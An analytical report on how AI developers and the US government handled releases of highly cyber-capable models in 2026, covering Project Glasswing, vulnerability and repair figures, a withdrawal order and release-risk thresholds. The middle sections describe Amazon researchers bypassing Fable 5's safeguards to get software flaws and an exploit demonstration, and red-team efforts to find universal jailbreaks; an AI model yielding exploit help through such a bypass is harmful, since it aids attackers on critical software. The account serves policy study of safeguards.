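On April 7, 2026, Anthropic made its most restrictive release to that point, offering Claude Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity defenders instead of selling it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

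In its system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic thought that if it released the model to everyone, the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would still be low, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic based its decision on the danger of cyberattacks, for which its policy had no threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, the gap arose because one version of the policy put off setting a cyber threshold and the next dropped the cyber category. Anthropic confirmed in a footnote that the policy did not require it to restrict the model.

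Standard tests could no longer show how strong the model was. It solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from one hacking benchmark, in all ten attempts at each. On another, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's performance on real software. For some other dangers, Anthropic had to rely on noisy trends and on reports from its staff, which it described as subjective and not necessarily reliable.

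Anthropic also had to decide earlier whether to let its own employees use the model, a decision outsiders usually don't see. For the first time, it spent 24 hours checking an early version for signs that it might damage the company's systems before making it widely available to staff on February 24. A developer that uses a model internally has already accepted some risk, although the worked example scores withholding as zero.

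Anthropic put no probability on a catastrophic cyberattack. It cited an estimate that cybercrime already costs around $500 billion a year, but did not estimate how much a public release would add. Outsiders can't infer the probability from a company's choice of trusted access either, because that choice also depends on how averse the company is to risk. In the worked example, a risk-neutral developer prefers trusted access to a public API only if the API's chance of catastrophe is above 0.81%, while a developer with a risk tolerance of $250 billion prefers it even at 0.1%.

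### What the partners did with their head start

Mozilla gave the most detailed public account. Its *The zero-days are numbered* announced that version 150 of the Firefox browser fixed 271 security flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. An earlier collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla found no kind of flaw that humans could find but the model couldn't. It also concluded that an elite human researcher could have found the same flaws as the model.

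According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 180 of the 271 flaws were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser, so a flaw rated high wouldn't necessarily have been enough on its own. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April, including those found by other means, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

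The rise from 22 to 271 overstates what the new model contributed, because between the two releases Mozilla built its own system for directing AI models at parts of the code and testing what they reported. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better system, and the system had already found many flaws using Opus 4.6. The marginal benefit of Mythos Preview is the number of flaws it found that Opus 4.6 would have missed in the same system, which Mozilla did not report.

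The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners together had so far found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, with most partners finding hundreds each. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and serious.

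Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious open-source flaws to the people who maintain the software, who had repaired 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. If all 75 repairs came in the six and a half weeks after the April announcement, repairing the rest of the 3,900 at the same pace would take more than six years. Even at ten times that pace it would take seven or eight months. (Anthropic expected the pace to rise, because most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, and it had probably missed some repairs that nobody announced.)

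Companies fixing their own code did better. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair over 2,100 flaws. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, whereas volunteers maintain much open-source software. A head start therefore helps defenders who already have staff the most, and a developer that measures the benefit of trusted access by counting discovered flaws will overestimate that benefit.

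### From trusted access to the public

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to offer models of that class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. In June, it expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have models this capable within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards.

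Under that forecast, waiting would have a limited effect, so Anthropic was mainly choosing how to use the months before rivals caught up. The forecast also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to release first, so outsiders might want to know how it decided its safeguards were ready.

On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the highly robust safeguards needed for a general release. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, the first widely available Mythos-class model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The release came nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, less than the 12 or 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated for a defenders' head start.

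Anthropic later reported that it, the US and British governments and several private organisations had tried for thousands of hours in total to break the safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It concluded that its measures made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market. The testing is real evidence for this claim that the marginal risk was small, but Anthropic did not say how small the risk had to be, or what result would have delayed the launch.

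### The order that withdrew two models

Three days later, the US government ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic checked what the bypass added to existing tools and found that several weaker models, including one with open weights, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. That evidence suggests the bypass gave an attacker almost no uplift. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which administered the order, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily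 strong.

The dispute seems to have been partly about which test to apply. If a regulator withdraws a model whenever someone gets past its safeguards, almost no advanced model can stay on the market, as Anthropic complained. The regulator could instead ask how much harm the bypass adds, but it would then need a comparison like Anthropic's, preferably from someone other than the developer. The government may have had other evidence, but it gave none in its letter.

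The 19-day interruption of the public API cost about $0.52 billion in benefits, by the worked example's figures. To outweigh that loss, the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe during those 19 days would have to exceed 0.052%. That is about 1% a year, ten times the example's estimate. A regulator could accept a lower threshold if the pause also led to lasting improvements in the safeguards, and a risk-averse regulator could accept a much lower one.

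The government restored access in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 the government cleared Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. His statement did not specify what requirements other developers' models would have to meet.

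Afterwards Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon bypass would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. A shared scale would help companies and governments decide how quickly to respond, though it doesn't estimate how many attackers would use a jailbreak or how much damage they would do. Anthropic also promised to give the government access to its most capable models and their safeguards before future releases.

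OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Within a few months, the government had thus influenced how both companies released their leading models, without a published limit on risk.

In October, Anthropic let security teams apply for three levels of trusted access, which had fewer restrictions than the public versions. At the end of November, it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported.

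### Kimi K3.1 Pro and what filtering removed

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026 and published its weights on November 4. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

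Filtering suits open weights better than a classifier does, because nobody who downloads the model can switch it off. But it removed only 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained. Someone could also restore some of the missing ability through further training, and a test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss would show how much. The 81% figure applies only to the model as Moonshot published it.

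Nobody knows how a score on this test relates to the chance of a catastrophe. If the two fell in proportion, filtering would lower the risk of open weights in the worked example from 1% to about 0.9% and raise their expected value from $4 billion to about $5 billion, still below the $9 billion for a public API. The risk could fall much further if successful attacks depend on the hardest tasks and filtering mostly affects those.

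### What decided each case

| Decision | Form of release | Main evidence or reason | Limit applied | Probability published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Open weights, smallest version first | Fear of mass-produced fake text | None | None |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Public, with added safeguards | Tests could not rule out help with weapons | Capability threshold | None |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Open weights | Worst-case training left it weaker than o3 | Capability threshold | None |
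| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Trusted access | Thousands of new software flaws | None for cyberattacks | Risk described in words |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Withdrawn, then restored in stages | A reported bypass | None published | None |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Limited at first | Government request | None published | None reported |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Open weights after filtering | Lower score on a hacking test | None reported | None reported |

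The developers reported test scores and counts of software flaws, but they did not estimate the number of likely attackers, the expected loss or the value of the benefits they would give up by waiting. When they had doubts, they usually changed who could use the model or what it would do, instead of simply releasing or withholding it. That is a sensible response to a danger they could not measure, and Opus 4 and Mythos Preview both reached some users sooner than if Anthropic had waited for a reliable estimate.

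Capability thresholds worked best when a model was clearly below them, as gpt-oss was. They were less helpful for Opus 4, which could not be clearly placed above or below them, and no help with the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview. Where thresholds fell short, companies relied on access restrictions, which depended on their judgement at the time.

### Why developers don't publish probabilities

Anthropic's account of its evidence on Mythos Preview suggests the main reason a developer might not give a numerical estimate of catastrophic risk. The company writes that its conclusion that catastrophic risks remain low "involves judgment calls". Late in testing, it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and it was not confident that it had found them all. A developer in that position could reasonably fear that a figure such as 0.02% would look far more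 reliable than it was.

Some of the evidence is also hard to publish, which makes a probability based on it hard for others to check. Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found until someone had fixed them. It also argued that help from AI had not caused the recent acceleration in its models' abilities, but withheld the details of its most direct evidence from the public because they were research-sensitive, though it told outside reviewers more.

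Stelling and colleagues answer, much as Koessler and colleagues do, that a company without a published limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders cannot easily challenge a limit set this way. A published limit would also make it obvious when the company relaxed its standards. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

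Those grades measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic, for example, did more than its policy required when it restricted Mythos Preview, but it could also have lifted the restriction without breaking the policy.

Anterola and colleagues are more concerned about competition. When companies define their thresholds differently and test them privately, one company can release models faster or more widely than its competitors while claiming to meet similar safety commitments. The same model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and DeepMind's on how much harm it is expected to add. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum standards that are based on expected harm and that outsiders could audit.

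But when they tried to calculate such a standard for biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. Stelling and colleagues also accept that methods for analysing AI risk may still need development. Even the best practices in the industry scored lowest in this area, at 39%, compared with 75% for governance. The critics therefore partly agree with the developers about the evidence, but disagree about whether its weakness excuses developers from stating a standard.

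A developer could meet much of the criticism without claiming to know the probability by publishing a wide range, or the break-even probability above which it would not release the model. Readers might reasonably take "very low but not negligible" to mean anything from 0.001% to 1%. In the worked example, a risk-neutral developer would open the API at 0.001% but not at 1%.
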